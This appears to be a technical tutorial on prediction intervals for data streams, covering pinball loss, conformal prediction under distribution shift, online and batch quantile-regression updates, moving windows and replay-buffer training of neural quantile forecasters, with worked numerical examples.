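# Prediction intervals for data streams: updating quantile forecasts as the data change

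## Prediction intervals, quantiles and data that change

A prediction interval is a range of values that should contain a future observation with a stated frequency. A grid operator might give a 90% interval of 100 to 140 megawatts for demand at noon tomorrow. Over many such forecasts, about nine outcomes in ten should fall inside their intervals. Unlike a single best guess, an interval shows the likely size of the error, and decisions such as how much reserve power to buy or how many hospital beds to keep free often depend on that size. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes how the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a collection of forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asked contributing teams for a median and eleven intervals at levels from 10% to 98%.

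A forecaster fitted to past data can produce intervals that contain 90% of the outcomes in that data but miss far more than 10% of outcomes a year later, because the process generating the data has changed. This problem is most serious for data streams, in which observations keep arriving with no fixed end. Online methods address this by slightly adjusting the forecaster, or a correction applied to its intervals, whenever new outcomes arrive.

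### Two quantile forecasts make an interval

The 95% quantile of an uncertain quantity is the value it stays below with probability 0.95. If a model puts the 5% quantile of tomorrow's demand at 100 and the 95% quantile at 140, demand should fall below 100 one time in twenty and above 140 equally often. It should fall between them the other 90% of the time, so the two forecasts form a 90% prediction interval. In general, an interval with target miscoverage α (the share of outcomes allowed to fall outside it) runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile.

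A model can produce quantile forecasts if its training minimises the right error measure. For a quantile level τ, a forecast q and an outcome y, that measure is the pinball loss:

L(q, y) = τ × (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y < q.

Suppose the past outcomes are 10, 12, 13, 15 and 20, and we want a single number q that forecasts the 70% quantile. Each unit by which an outcome exceeds q adds 0.7 to the loss, and each unit by which it falls below q adds 0.3.

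| Forecast q | Total distance to outcomes above q | Total distance to outcomes below q | Total pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 2 | 9.0 |
| 13 | 9 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 4 | 14 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 0 | 30 | 9.0 |

The loss is smallest at 15, the lowest value with at least 70% of the outcomes at or below it. When q is between 13 and 15, three outcomes lie below it and two above, so each extra unit adds 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to the loss and removes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. Past 15, four outcomes lie below q and one above, so each extra unit adds 1.2 and removes only 0.7. With many outcomes, the additions and reductions balance when (1 − τ) times the share below q equals τ times the share above it, which happens exactly when the share below is τ. At the 95% level, an outcome one unit above the forecast adds nineteen times as much loss as an outcome one unit below.

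In 1978, the economists Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett built a regression method on this loss, with quantiles that depend linearly on the inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that almost any other base model, including a neural network, can also do quantile regression if its loss is replaced with the pinball loss.

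### Coverage, width and the interval score

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and miscoverage is the share that fall outside. Width is the upper bound minus the lower bound. Sun, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation for Regressive Analyses on Evolving Data Streams*, recommend reporting coverage and width together, with the average width divided by the range of the observed outcomes so that data sets on different scales can be compared.

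A method can meet its coverage target with useless intervals. *AdaptiveConformal* (Susmann et al., 2024), which describes a software package for interval forecasting, gives the example of a method with a 50% target that alternates between intervals of zero and infinite width. Its coverage tends to 50%.

The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, puts width and misses on one scale, where lower is better. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y it equals

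The interval score of a prediction interval [l, u] with nominal coverage 1 − α is its width, u − l, plus a penalty if the observed value y falls outside it. The penalty is (2/α) × (l − y) if y < l and (2/α) × (y − u) if y > u.

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the penalty factor is 20. If the interval runs from 100 to 140 megawatts and demand turns out to be 130, the score is the width, 40. If demand is 150, the score is 40 + 20 × 10 = 240. Raising the upper bound by one megawatt adds 1 to the score when the outcome falls inside the interval and subtracts 19 when it falls well above the bound. The wider interval therefore lowers the average score only if outcomes exceed the bound more than one time in twenty, so the best upper bound is again the 95% quantile.

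The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses of the two quantile forecasts, multiplied by 2/α, which is 20 here. For the hit at 130, the losses are 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the score is 20 × 2 = 40. For the miss at 150, they are 2.5 and 9.5, so the score is 20 × 12 = 240. Bracher and colleagues stress that the score is proper, meaning that forecasters gain nothing on average by reporting bounds other than those they believe. The penalty for a miss grows with its distance from the interval, so one extreme outcome can dominate the average over a short stream. Coverage and width are therefore worth reading alongside the score.

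### The split conformal correction

Intervals taken straight from a fitted model tend to be too narrow, because the model's errors on its own training data are smaller than its errors on new data. Split conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed in the early 2000s, corrects for this with data that the model has never seen:

1. Divide the past data into two parts and fit the model on one of them.
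2. For each observation in the other part, compute a score, a number that measures how far the outcome lies from the forecast. The usual choice is the absolute error.
3. Sort the n scores and take as threshold the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new observation, report the forecast plus and minus the threshold.

With 19 stored scores and α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the second-largest score. If that score is 17 megawatts and the model forecasts 120, the interval runs from 103 to 137. With fewer than nine scores, the position exceeds the number of scores, so the interval is infinite.

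The new outcome falls inside the interval with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the model and the distribution of the data, provided the observations are exchangeable. This means that every ordering of them is equally probable, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. With 19 stored scores, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the eighteenth smallest stored score. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) proved in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* that the intervals are not much too wide either. If ties between scores have probability zero, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For 90% intervals, coverage therefore lies between 90% and 95% with 19 scores, and between 90% and 90.1% with 999.

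Coverage is an average over all the situations that the data may contain. A method can cover 90% of days overall but 95% of mild days and 75% of hot ones. Lei and colleagues note that coverage at every input value is a much stronger property, which intervals of finite length cannot have without further assumptions about the model and the data.

Adding the same threshold everywhere also gives every interval the same width. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) instead applies the correction to a pair of quantile forecasts, so the width can vary with the inputs. For an outcome y and bounds l and u, the score is the larger of l − y and y − u, which is positive outside the interval and negative inside it. With bounds of 100 and 140, an outcome of 150 scores 10 and one of 130 scores −10. The threshold comes from the sorted scores as before, and the method moves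 both bounds outwards by that amount. A threshold of 4 widens the interval to 96 to 144, while a threshold of −3 narrows an overly cautious interval to 103 to 137. The average guarantee is the same, but *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that how evenly coverage is spread over different inputs still depends on the accuracy of the two quantile models.

### How a shift breaks the guarantee

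Susmann and colleagues illustrate their algorithms with a stream of 500 values drawn from a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the first 250 values and 0.1 afterwards. The point forecast is always zero, the true mean, and the target coverage is 80%. A threshold of 0.256 on either side of the forecast achieves this in the first half. If the threshold stays the same in the second half, the intervals cover 99% of outcomes and are twice as wide as they need to be.

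If the two halves run in the opposite order, the quiet regime comes first and its correct threshold is 0.128. Once the standard deviation doubles, an interval with that threshold contains only 48% of outcomes. The counting argument fails because the new scores are no longer equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking and instead cluster near the top. Average coverage over the whole stream is 64%, which describes neither half, so coverage over a short window (local coverage) needs to be distinguished from coverage over the whole stream (long-run coverage).

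Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, tested a conformal method on electricity transfers between two Australian states, recorded from 1996 to 1999, with a target coverage of 90%. Its intervals covered 85.2% of outcomes in the original time order and 89.9% after a random shuffle of the same 3,444 observations. Since the shuffle changed only the order, the gap of about five points comes from the loss of exchangeability. Most of the shortfall occurred in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisiest.

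The method in that test refitted its linear model at every step on all the data so far, giving every observation equal weight. Frequent refitting does not remove the problem if old data keep their full influence. In simulations in the same paper, the method's coverage fell from 90.0% on a stable stream to 83.5% on a stream with two abrupt changes and 83.8% on one that drifted steadily.

Barber and colleagues also bound the loss of coverage. Each stored observation is assigned a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the distribution of the whole data set changes when that observation and the new one trade places. Coverage falls short of 1 − α by at most the sum of these numbers divided by n + 1. If 30 of 99 stored scores date from an unrelated earlier regime and the other 69 from the current one, the shortfall is at most 30 percentage points, so a 90% interval is still guaranteed 60%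 coverage. The actual loss is often far smaller than this worst case. The bound grows with the share of stored scores that are out of date and with how badly out of date they are.

### What can change, and how fast

A stream can change in its inputs, in the relation between inputs and outcome, or in the noise around that relation. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls a change in the inputs virtual drift and a change in the distribution of the outcome for given inputs real drift. A change in the noise is therefore real drift, but it needs a different repair from a change in the relation.

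Suppose a summer has more hot days than usual, but demand on a hot day has not changed. Quantile forecasts that are accurate at every temperature keep their coverage. An interval method that covers 95% of mild days and 75% of hot ones loses coverage as hot days become more common. Its overall coverage is 90% when a quarter of the days are hot and 85% when half are. A change in an input that does not affect the outcome, and that the model therefore ignores, does no harm because the scores stay the same. If the model ignores an input that does affect the outcome, a shift in that input changes the errors and can change coverage.

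When the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes, an old model's intervals are centred in the wrong place. In the simulation with abrupt changes, Barber and colleagues moved the four coefficients of a linear relation from (2, 1, 0, 0) to (0, −2, −1, 0) and kept the standard deviation of the noise at 1. A model frozen before that change would then make errors with a standard deviation of √15, about 3.9. Its old 90% interval, the forecast plus or minus 1.64, would contain about a third of the outcomes. Making the interval almost four times as wide would restore 90% coverage, but a model fitted to the new coefficients would reach 90% at the old width.

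When only the noise changes, the forecast stays well centred and just the interval width needs adjusting. If the noise rises, too many outcomes fall outside the intervals, and if it falls, the intervals are wider than necessary. A change in the inputs can show up in the inputs themselves, but a change in the noise or in the relation between inputs and outcomes is usually undetectable without outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

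Any of these changes can be abrupt, with one observation from the old regime and the next from the new, or gradual. Sun and colleagues distinguish two forms of gradual change: a period in which observations from both regimes alternate, and an incremental transition through intermediate states. Regimes can also recur, as seasons do. The speed of change affects how a forecaster should use past data. The day after an abrupt change, nearly all stored data are misleading and there are almost no new data to replace them, whereas under slow drift the most recent data always nearly match current conditions.

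### Forecast, observe, update

Online methods share one protocol. At each time step:

1. The inputs arrive and the method issues its interval, before the outcome is known.
2. The outcome arrives, and with it the hit or miss, the score and the loss.
3. The method updates its internal state and moves on to the next step.

*Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler, 2026) separates that state into two components, the model that makes the forecast and the threshold that turns it into an interval. A method can update either or both. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) leaves the model unchanged, but widens the interval after a miss and narrows it after a hit. Updates must use little memory and computation, because a stream may be too long to store and too fast for lengthy computation. For a linear model with p coefficients, the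 tested method that requires the least computation needs on the order of p² operations per observation, however long the stream has been running.

Forecasters trained offline, by contrast, can be frozen or periodically refitted. A frozen forecaster is fitted and calibrated once, on a fixed set of past data, and does not adapt to any later shift. A periodically refitted forecaster is retrained on a schedule, say once a month, on the whole history or a recent window. It is also frozen between refits, so a change the day after a monthly refit goes uncorrected for a month. However, each refit can pass over the data many times, so it may extract more from them than a single small update can.

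The protocol also makes testing fair, because each interval is recorded before its outcome arrives. Every observation can first test the method and then train it, so no separate test set is needed. Sun and colleagues describe averaging the results over the whole stream so far, which gives the overall performance, and over a sliding window of the latest observations, which shows how quickly a method recovers after a change.

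Theoretical results for online methods often concern regret, which is the method's total loss over the stream minus that of a reference forecaster chosen with hindsight, such as the best fixed threshold. If regret grows more slowly than the number of observations, the method's average loss is no worse than the reference's in the long run.

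## Updating a quantile model from one observation or a small batch

The way to keep a quantile model current with the least computation is to adjust its coefficients slightly after each outcome and then discard the observation. The pinball loss determines the direction and size of the adjustment.

### The subgradient step

A linear quantile model forecasts q = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d. The x's are the inputs, and the first is usually the constant 1, so that β₁ serves as an intercept. Raising q by one unit lowers the pinball loss by τ if the outcome y lies above q, and adds 1 − τ to it if y lies below. One unit of β_j moves q by x_j, so the slope of the loss in β_j is −τx_j for an outcome above the forecast and (1 − τ)x_j for an outcome below it. The update moves each coefficient against its slope, scaled by the step size η:

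β_j ← β_j + η × τ × x_j if y > q, and β_j ← β_j − η × (1 − τ) × x_j if y < q.

The loss has a kink at y = q, where the step can use any slope between those on either side. Such a slope is a subgradient, so the update is called a subgradient step.

For the 95% quantile, an outcome above the forecast moves the forecast up with weight 0.95, and an outcome below moves it down with weight 0.05. These updates cancel on average when 5% of outcomes lie above the forecast.

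Suppose a demand model has an intercept of 140 megawatts and a coefficient of 5 on standardised temperature. On a day with temperature 2, its 95% forecast is 150. With a step size of 0.5 and an outcome of 160, the intercept rises by 0.475 and the temperature coefficient by 0.95, so the forecast for the same temperature becomes 152.4. An outcome of 148 would have lowered the forecast from 150 to 149.9. An outcome of 400 would have had the same effect as 160, because the update depends only on whether the outcome is above or below the forecast. A single faulty meter reading therefore has little effect, but a forecast that is suddenly wrong by 100 megawatts is corrected no faster than one that is wrong by 10.

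When two such models, each with only an intercept, give the bounds of a 90% interval, an outcome inside the interval raises the lower bound by 0.05η and lowers the upper bound by 0.05η, which narrows the interval by 0.1η. An outcome above the interval raises the lower bound by 0.05η and the upper bound by 0.95η, which widens the interval by 0.9η. An outcome below lowers them by 0.95η and 0.05η, which also widens it by 0.9η. The width is stable when one outcome in ten falls outside the interval. With η = 0.5, it takes about 22 outcomes outside the interval to widen it by 10 megawatts, and 200 inside to narrow it by the same amount. Adaptive conformal inference follows the same pattern, but moves a threshold instead of the model.

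### A small batch holds few tail outcomes

When several outcomes arrive together, the usual update averages their contributions and takes one step. If two outcomes in a batch of eight exceed the 95% forecast, those two each contribute +0.95 to the intercept's update and the other six each contribute −0.05. These sum to 1.6, an average of 0.2, so the intercept rises by 0.2 times the step size. The average contribution to the intercept is always the share of outcomes above the forecast minus the target share, here 0.25 − 0.05.

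The push can take only a few, widely spaced values. The table gives the probability of each value for independent outcomes, first when the 95% forecast is correct and then when outcomes exceed it 10% of the time instead of 5%.

| Outcomes above the forecast, out of 8 | Average push on the intercept | Probability if 5% exceed | Probability if 10% exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 66% | 43% |
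| 1 | +0.075 | 28% | 38% |
| 2 | +0.2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 or more | +0.325 or more | 1% | 4% |

A batch of eight always moves the intercept, even when the model is correct, because the number of exceedances is a whole number and 5% of eight is 0.4. The update usually leaves the forecast a little too low and occasionally much too high. When the exceedance rate has doubled to 10%, 43% of batches still contain no exceedances and push the forecast further down. The average push is then 0.05 upward, but its standard deviation across batches is about 0.11.

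It takes about 76 outcomes, nearly ten such batches, before the expected surplus of exceedances is twice the standard deviation of their count under a correct forecast. Over 76 outcomes, we expect 3.8 exceedances under a correct forecast, with a standard deviation of 1.9, and 7.6 under the faulty one. No update rule can avoid this scarcity of exceedances. Under normally distributed noise, even the best offline estimate of a 95% quantile needs about 2.8 times as many observations as an estimate of the median to reach the same accuracy.

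### Step sizes when the coefficients never change

In *Online Quantile Regression*, Shen, Xia and Zhou (2025) worked out how large the steps should be when the whole stream comes from one linear model with fixed coefficients. They assume normally distributed inputs, and noise with a finite mean absolute value but possibly infinite variance. They measure error as the distance between the estimated and true coefficients. The right step-size schedule depends on how much data each update can use.

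| Data used in each update | Successive step sizes | Data kept afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | Shrink geometrically, then like 1/t | None |
| A batch at least of the order of d, the number of coefficients | Shrink geometrically, then stay constant, then shrink like 1/t | None |
| All observations so far | Shrink geometrically, then stay constant | All |

The step-size schedules start the same way because nearly all outcomes for a given input fall on the same side of the prediction when the model is far from the truth. The gradient then has about the same size however large the error is, so the step size has to shrink in proportion to the remaining error. When the model is updated from one observation at a time, this phase takes on the order of d log(initial error / noise) observations.

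Close to the true model, upward and downward pushes almost cancel, so a single observation is mostly noise. Steps proportional to 1/t average that noise out. A batch removes part of the noise before the step, so in a middle range a constant step cuts the squared error by a fixed fraction per update, until the noise remaining in the batch dominates. If every update uses the full history, the noise in the average push keeps falling as data accumulate, and the step can stay constant. Under all three schedules, the squared error after N observations is of the order of d/N, and an offline method can improve on this by at most a constant factor.

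For regret relative to the true coefficients, Shen and colleagues obtain a bound of the order of d × E + d × log(N/d) for single observations, where E is the initial error. For batches of size n, the bound is E + (d/n) × log(N/n), but this counts each batch only once because the loss of a batch is an average over its n outcomes. Counting every outcome multiplies the bound by n, giving n × E + d × log(N/n). Since n has to be at least of the order of d, this is no improvement on the bound for single observations. Batching does save computation. With 20,000 observations and 100 coefficients, the batched method took about 2 seconds on a laptop with batches of 100, against 10 seconds for single observations and more than 2 minutes for an offline fit.

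Offline fitting was the most accurate in that simulation, though only slightly with 50,000 observations. Shen and colleagues advise fitting offline when the stream is short. They also predicted the popularity of economic news articles on Facebook from seven inputs, with 20,000 articles for training and 9,928 for testing. The mean absolute error was 8.19 for the offline quantile fit, 8.51 for batched updates, 8.58 for single updates and 9.88 for ordinary least squares. The error was therefore 4% to 5% higher with online updating than with the offline quantile fit. They split the articles at random, so any change over time affected the training and test sets equally, and the comparison could not show any benefit from adapting to change.

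Online updating can initially make a good model, such as one trained offline, worse even if the data have not changed. In the final phase, the step size is a constant divided by the sum of t and an offset. A large constant gives the best long-run convergence rate, but it can at first move the model further from the truth than where it started. A small constant avoids this early damage but makes convergence slower than necessary.

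Shrinking steps are the wrong choice when the coefficients drift, because the model reacts more slowly the longer it has run. For example, an intercept-only model of a 95% quantile might use a step size of 10/t, which is close to the most efficient choice for normal noise with standard deviation 1. If the outcomes shift up by 3 after 10,000 observations, the forecast needs at least 3,700 more observations to catch up, or five months of hourly data, even if every one of them pushes it upwards. The same shift after 100 observations would take at least 37.

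The same limitation applies to more flexible models. *Online Quantile Regression for Nonparametric Additive Models* (Zhan, 2026) replaces the straight-line effect of each input with a sum of curves, such as sines and cosines, and adds curves as observations accumulate. After each subgradient step, the method shrinks the coefficients if the sum of their absolute values exceeds a limit, which keeps the forecasts bounded. It stores no past data and converges at the best possible rate for smooth effects. But its steps also shrink like 1/t, and the proof requires independent observations from one distribution.

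### Carrying summaries from batch to batch

Another way to avoid storing the data is to fit the model fully to each batch and combine the fits. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2018) explain in *Quantile Regression Under Memory Constraint* why simple averaging fails for quantiles. A quantile estimate from m observations has a bias of order 1/m. Averaging many batches reduces the random variation but not the bias, which dominates once the total number of observations is large compared with m².

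The bias is severe for small batches and extreme quantiles. In a batch of eight, the value that minimises the pinball loss at the 95% level is the largest outcome. For normal noise with standard deviation 1, the largest of eight averages 1.42, while the true quantile is 1.645. Averaging the estimates from a million batches would still give about 1.42, which 7.7% of outcomes exceed instead of the intended 5%.

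Chen and colleagues fit an ordinary quantile regression only to one initial batch. They then smooth the abrupt switch between "above" and "below" in the pinball loss, so that the solution can be written with weighted sums of the inputs and of their cross-products. They add up these sums across batches and solve one system of linear equations to get new coefficients. After a few rounds, the estimate is as accurate as a fit to all the data. A version for streams refines the estimate as batches arrive.

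Renewable estimators take this idea further by keeping the previous coefficients and a matrix that records how sharply the past loss curves around them. When a batch arrives, the method uses both to approximate the loss on all earlier data with a parabola, adds the loss on the new batch and minimises the sum. *Renewable estimation in linear expectile regression models with streaming data sets* (2026) applies this to expectiles, which are similar to quantiles but based on squared instead of absolute errors. *Online survival analysis with quantile regression* (2025) also uses summaries of earlier batches to update quantile models of survival times. Shen and colleagues point out two drawbacks of existing methods of this kind for quantiles. Storage grows with the square of the number of coefficients, so a model with 100 coefficients needs a matrix of 10,000 entries, and the theory requires batch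 sizes to keep growing.

The matrix also determines how much influence a new batch has. If all batches are alike, the 100th gets a weight of 1/100 and the 1,000th a weight of 1/1,000. The model therefore weights old and new data equally, as a refit on the full history would, and reacts to a shift just as slowly.

Cao and Wang (2026), in *Renewable Online Expectile Regression for Heterogeneous Streaming Data with Abnormal Batches*, deal with batches that do not fit the model. Their procedure computes the average push that the new batch would give the current coefficients and tests whether chance can explain its size. If not, it skips the batch and leaves the coefficients and the matrix unchanged. They see two weaknesses in such accept-or-reject rules, which are that the result depends on the cut-off and that rejecting a whole batch discards its sound observations. Their alternative gives a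 suspicious batch a smaller weight.

Their method is for expectiles, but an analogous test for an intercept-only 95% quantile has little power on a small batch. At the usual 5% significance level, it rejects a batch of eight with two or more exceedances, which happens to 6% of batches when the model is correct and only 19% when the exceedance rate has doubled. Both strategies also treat a departure from the earlier data as contamination. That is right for a batch from a broken sensor, but after a lasting shift, a test that reliably detects the change rejects every batch from the new regime, and the model stays fitted to the old one. A single batch cannot distinguish a broken sensor from the first day of a new regime, because both can produce the same outcomes.

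### Keeping the step constant

With a constant step size, the model can keep reacting to new data, but its estimates never stop fluctuating. In *Finite-Sample Distribution Theory and Efficient Large-Scale Inference for Online Quantile Regression*, Wei, Li and colleagues (October 2026) show that the squared error after a finite number n of updates is at most of the order of (1 − λη)ⁿ + η, where η is the step size and λ depends on the inputs and on how densely the outcomes lie around the quantile. The first term is the influence of the starting point, which fades geometrically. The second is the permanent fluctuation, so once the first has faded, the typical error is proportional to the square root of the step size.

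Their formulas give concrete numbers for an intercept-only model of the 95% quantile under normal noise with standard deviation 1:

| Step size | Outcomes needed to halve an error | Typical fluctuation of the bound | Share of outcomes above a bound that is off by that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 670 | 0.05 | 4.5% to 5.5% |
| 0.1 | about 67 | 0.15 | 3.6% to 6.8% |

The halving times hold for small errors. A tenfold larger step makes the bound adjust ten times as fast but fluctuate about three times as much. The choice of step size depends on how fast the data drift.

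Wei and colleagues assume independent observations from one distribution, so their theory does not cover drift directly. But it holds for any starting point, including the outdated coefficients left by an abrupt change to a new stable regime. The bound implies that the influence of these coefficients shrinks at the same geometric rate. However, the permitted step size falls as the run gets longer, so the guarantee does not extend to an endless stream with one fixed step.

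Averaging the successive estimates should reduce the fluctuation, but Wei and colleagues show that averaging all of them with a constant step can leave a bias that never becomes negligible beside the random error. In their counterexample, the outcomes lie between 0 and 1 with a median of 0.707, and the model starts at 0. For every step size up to 0.1, the bias of the average is at least 0.1/√n, and the random error also shrinks like 1/√n. The bias persists because large steps bias even the later estimates, while small steps make the early estimates affect the average for too long. Dropping the early estimates and averaging the rest makes the bias negligible, provided that the step is small enough for the run. If the dropped share of the run shrinks to zero as the run grows, the average is as precise as an offline fit to all the data.

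In simulations at the median with a million observations, a step size of 0.01 and the first tenth dropped, the errors closely followed the predicted normal distribution over 10,000 repetitions. Updating was more than 100 times faster than fitting the full data set. The resulting intervals are for the model's coefficients, not future outcomes. If the stream changes, a long average mixes estimates from before and after the change, so a forecaster that has to follow drift should use the latest estimate or average only recent ones.

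### Refitting on a moving window

Time-adaptive quantile regression keeps a window of past observations, replaces the oldest with each new one and computes the exact quantile regression on the window, so it needs no step size. *Time-adaptive quantile regression* (2008), by Jan Kloppenborg Møller and two colleagues, made this computationally practical. Quantile regression is a linear optimisation problem, and in its solution the fitted surface passes exactly through as many observations as there are coefficients. The simplex algorithm exchanges one of these observations for another until no exchange lowers the loss. Replacing one observation among thousands rarely changes the solution much, so the algorithm can start from the previous solution. On wind power data, the method beat a static quantile regression on every performance measure in the paper.

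Jørgensen, Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Methods for Error Correction of Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasts*, applied it to hourly wind production in Denmark, with a window of 5,000 hours. The algorithm often found the new solution within two exchanges. Their inputs were 51 simulated production scenarios from weather forecasts, either raw or corrected by a neural network that they trained only once. They tested the forecasts on 5,112 hours from March to October 2024, after removing hours in which producers had probably shut turbines down for market or grid reasons.

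The moving window reduced the average pinball loss over levels from 5% to 95% compared with the raw scenarios in all four areas. With raw inputs, the reduction was 16% offshore in both West and East Denmark, 4% onshore in the west and 47% onshore in the east. In West Denmark, the neural correction made little difference offshore but raised the onshore reduction to 19%. An offline gradient-boosted quantile model, fitted to the training period, achieved 10% offshore and 18% onshore there. The moving window was therefore clearly better offshore, but onshore it was barely better with corrected inputs and much worse without them. The test covered a single period of seven months, so the ranking may depend on the season.

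A short window can produce very inaccurate forecasts. When Jørgensen and colleagues tried 192 hours, or eight days, some forecasts were 10 or even 100 times the actual production, because the window contained only calm weather when the wind picked up. A short window also contains few tail outcomes, which makes the problem worse. Only 5% of 192 hours, or fewer than ten observations, should be above the 95% forecast, while the model had 20 inputs from their neural network. A window of 5,000 hours would contain 250 such observations.

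*Predictive Densities for Day-Ahead Electricity Prices Using Time-Adaptive Quantile Regression* (2014) uses bins to keep rare conditions in the window. The method sorts past observations by the value of an input, such as the forecast price, and each new observation replaces the oldest one in its bin. A month of low prices therefore leaves the high-price observations in place. Each quantile level had its own number and size of bins, because the best memory length differs between the centre and the tails. On three years of hourly prices in Western Denmark, the forecasts beat four simple benchmarks overall and gave more reliable quantiles than a standard model of changing variance. Neural forecasters can keep older observations in training with a replay buffer, a store of past observations that supplies small training batches. The bins for rare conditions hold the oldest data, so forecasts for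 those conditions are the slowest to reflect a change in how the outcome responds to the inputs.

Like the subgradient step, a moving window raises a high quantile forecast faster than it lowers it. If outcomes jump far above their old range, an intercept-only 95% quantile forecast with a 5,000-hour window reaches the new level within eleven days, once 250 hours of new outcomes fill the top 5% of the window. If outcomes instead drop far below their old range, old outcomes occupy the top 5% until only 250 of them remain, so the forecast stays at the old level and the interval is far too wide for about 4,750 hours, more than six months.

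## Reusing stored observations to train neural quantile forecasters

A neural network can learn more complicated relations between inputs and outcomes than a linear quantile model, but updating it on the newest observation alone is risky. Forecasts for all inputs share the network's weights, so a step that corrects tonight's forecast also shifts the forecasts for winter mornings. Consecutive observations also resemble each other. The 168 hourly updates from a mild week all fit the network to mild weather, and the network may lose what it learned about cold weather, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) demonstrates this on images of handwritten digits. A network trained on one pair of digits after another lost much of its accuracy on the early pairs, while one that also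 trained on stored examples kept most of it.

At each update, the method draws a small batch from a replay buffer of stored observations, so that one step reflects many different conditions and each observation can be used in many updates. Larger batches also contain more of the scarce tail outcomes. A batch of 128 contains on average 6.4 outcomes above a correct 95% quantile forecast, against 0.4 for a batch of eight. Drawing the same tail outcomes again reduces the noise of a step but adds no information, because the buffer cannot contain more of them than have occurred.

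### One update, step by step

Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Adaptive Prediction Intervals for Electricity Load Forecasting in Distribution Systems*, used a replay buffer to forecast quantiles of the next hour's electricity load from the previous 168 hourly values. Each quantile level has its own buffer and its own network, with one hidden layer of 128 units and about 21,800 parameters. An update goes as follows:

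1. The network issues its quantile forecast, and then the outcome arrives.
2. The method stores the inputs and the outcome with a priority equal to the highest in the buffer, which makes an early draw likely.
3. It draws 128 stored observations. The probability P of drawing an observation is its priority to the power σ, divided by the sum of these powers over the buffer. With σ = 0 all observations are equally likely, and with σ = 1 the probability is proportional to the priority.
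4. Each drawn observation receives an importance weight of (N × P) to the power −ρ, where N is the number of stored observations. The method divides these weights by the largest one.
5. The pinball loss of each drawn observation under the current network becomes its new priority.
6. The network takes one gradient step on the weighted average loss of the batch, with a step size of 0.001.

Suppose one stored outcome lies 10 megawatts above the 95% forecast and another lies 10 megawatts below it. Their pinball losses are 9.5 and 0.5, so with σ = 1 the method draws the first 19 times as often. With ρ = 1, it also gives the first one nineteenth of the second's weight each time it is drawn. The two effects cancel on average, and training moves the network toward the same forecast as under uniform sampling. With ρ below 1, they cancel only partly. Zhang and colleagues report the batch size and step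 size but not their values of σ and ρ.

Even with full correction, prioritised sampling can make the steps less noisy. Under a correct 95% forecast and normal noise, the 5% of outcomes above the forecast account for 19% of the total pinball loss. With σ = 1, a batch of 128 therefore contains about 25 of them. *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2020) proves that the noise is smallest when the sampling probability is proportional to the size of the loss's slope. For the pinball loss, that slope is 0.95 above the forecast and 0.05 below it, at any distance. The ideal batch would thus contain equal numbers of outcomes from each side, and an extreme outcome would be drawn no more often than one just above the forecast.

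### The squared loss and what it estimates

As printed, the batch loss in Zhang and colleagues' paper squares the pinball loss. The formula probably comes from reinforcement learning, where prioritised replay originated. There the priority is the absolute error, so squaring it gives the ordinary squared error. But squaring the pinball loss changes which forecast the network learns.

For a quantile level τ, the squared loss of a forecast q is τ²(y − q)² when the outcome lies above q and (1 − τ)²(q − y)² when it lies below. The expected loss is smallest where its slope is zero:

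τ² × (average excess above q) = (1 − τ)² × (average shortfall below q).

Both averages run over all outcomes, counting those on the other side of q as zero. With the unsquared loss, the condition compares the shares of outcomes above and below q. With the squared loss, it compares distances from q, so the solution is an expectile, which *Circular Expectiles* (2026) traces to work by Newey and Powell in 1987. At τ = 0.95, the weights are 0.9025 and 0.0025, a ratio of 361 to 1, and the solution is the expectile at level 0.997.

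For normal outcomes with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average excess is φ(q) − q(1 − Φ(q)), where φ is the density and Φ(q) the probability of an outcome below q. The average shortfall is larger by q. The condition therefore becomes φ(q) − q(1 − Φ(q)) = q/360, which gives q = 2.13, well above the 95% quantile of 1.64.

| Target coverage | Correct upper bound | Upper bound from the squared loss | Resulting coverage |
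|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.64 | 2.13 | 96.7% |
| 95% | 1.96 | 2.56 | 98.9% |

The intervals would be about 30% too wide in both cases, however long the network trained. The code may differ from the printed formula. If it averages the weighted pinball losses without squaring them, it would train the network toward the right quantile.

Removing the square is enough only if the importance weights fully correct for the prioritised sampling. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that prioritised sampling with partial correction has the same average effect as uniform sampling with a different loss. By the same argument, the pinball loss is in effect raised to the power 1 + σ(1 − ρ). With σ = 1 and no correction, the power is 2, and the upper bound is again 2.13. With ρ = 0.5, the power is 1.5 and the bound is about 1.9, which 2.9% of outcomes exceed instead of 5%. Forecasts that minimise such asymmetric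 power losses are called Lp-quantiles, which *On the Lp-quantiles for the Student t distribution* (2016) describes as a family that includes both quantiles and expectiles. If the loss really is squared, as printed, the power is 2 + σ(1 − ρ), and the bound is higher still.

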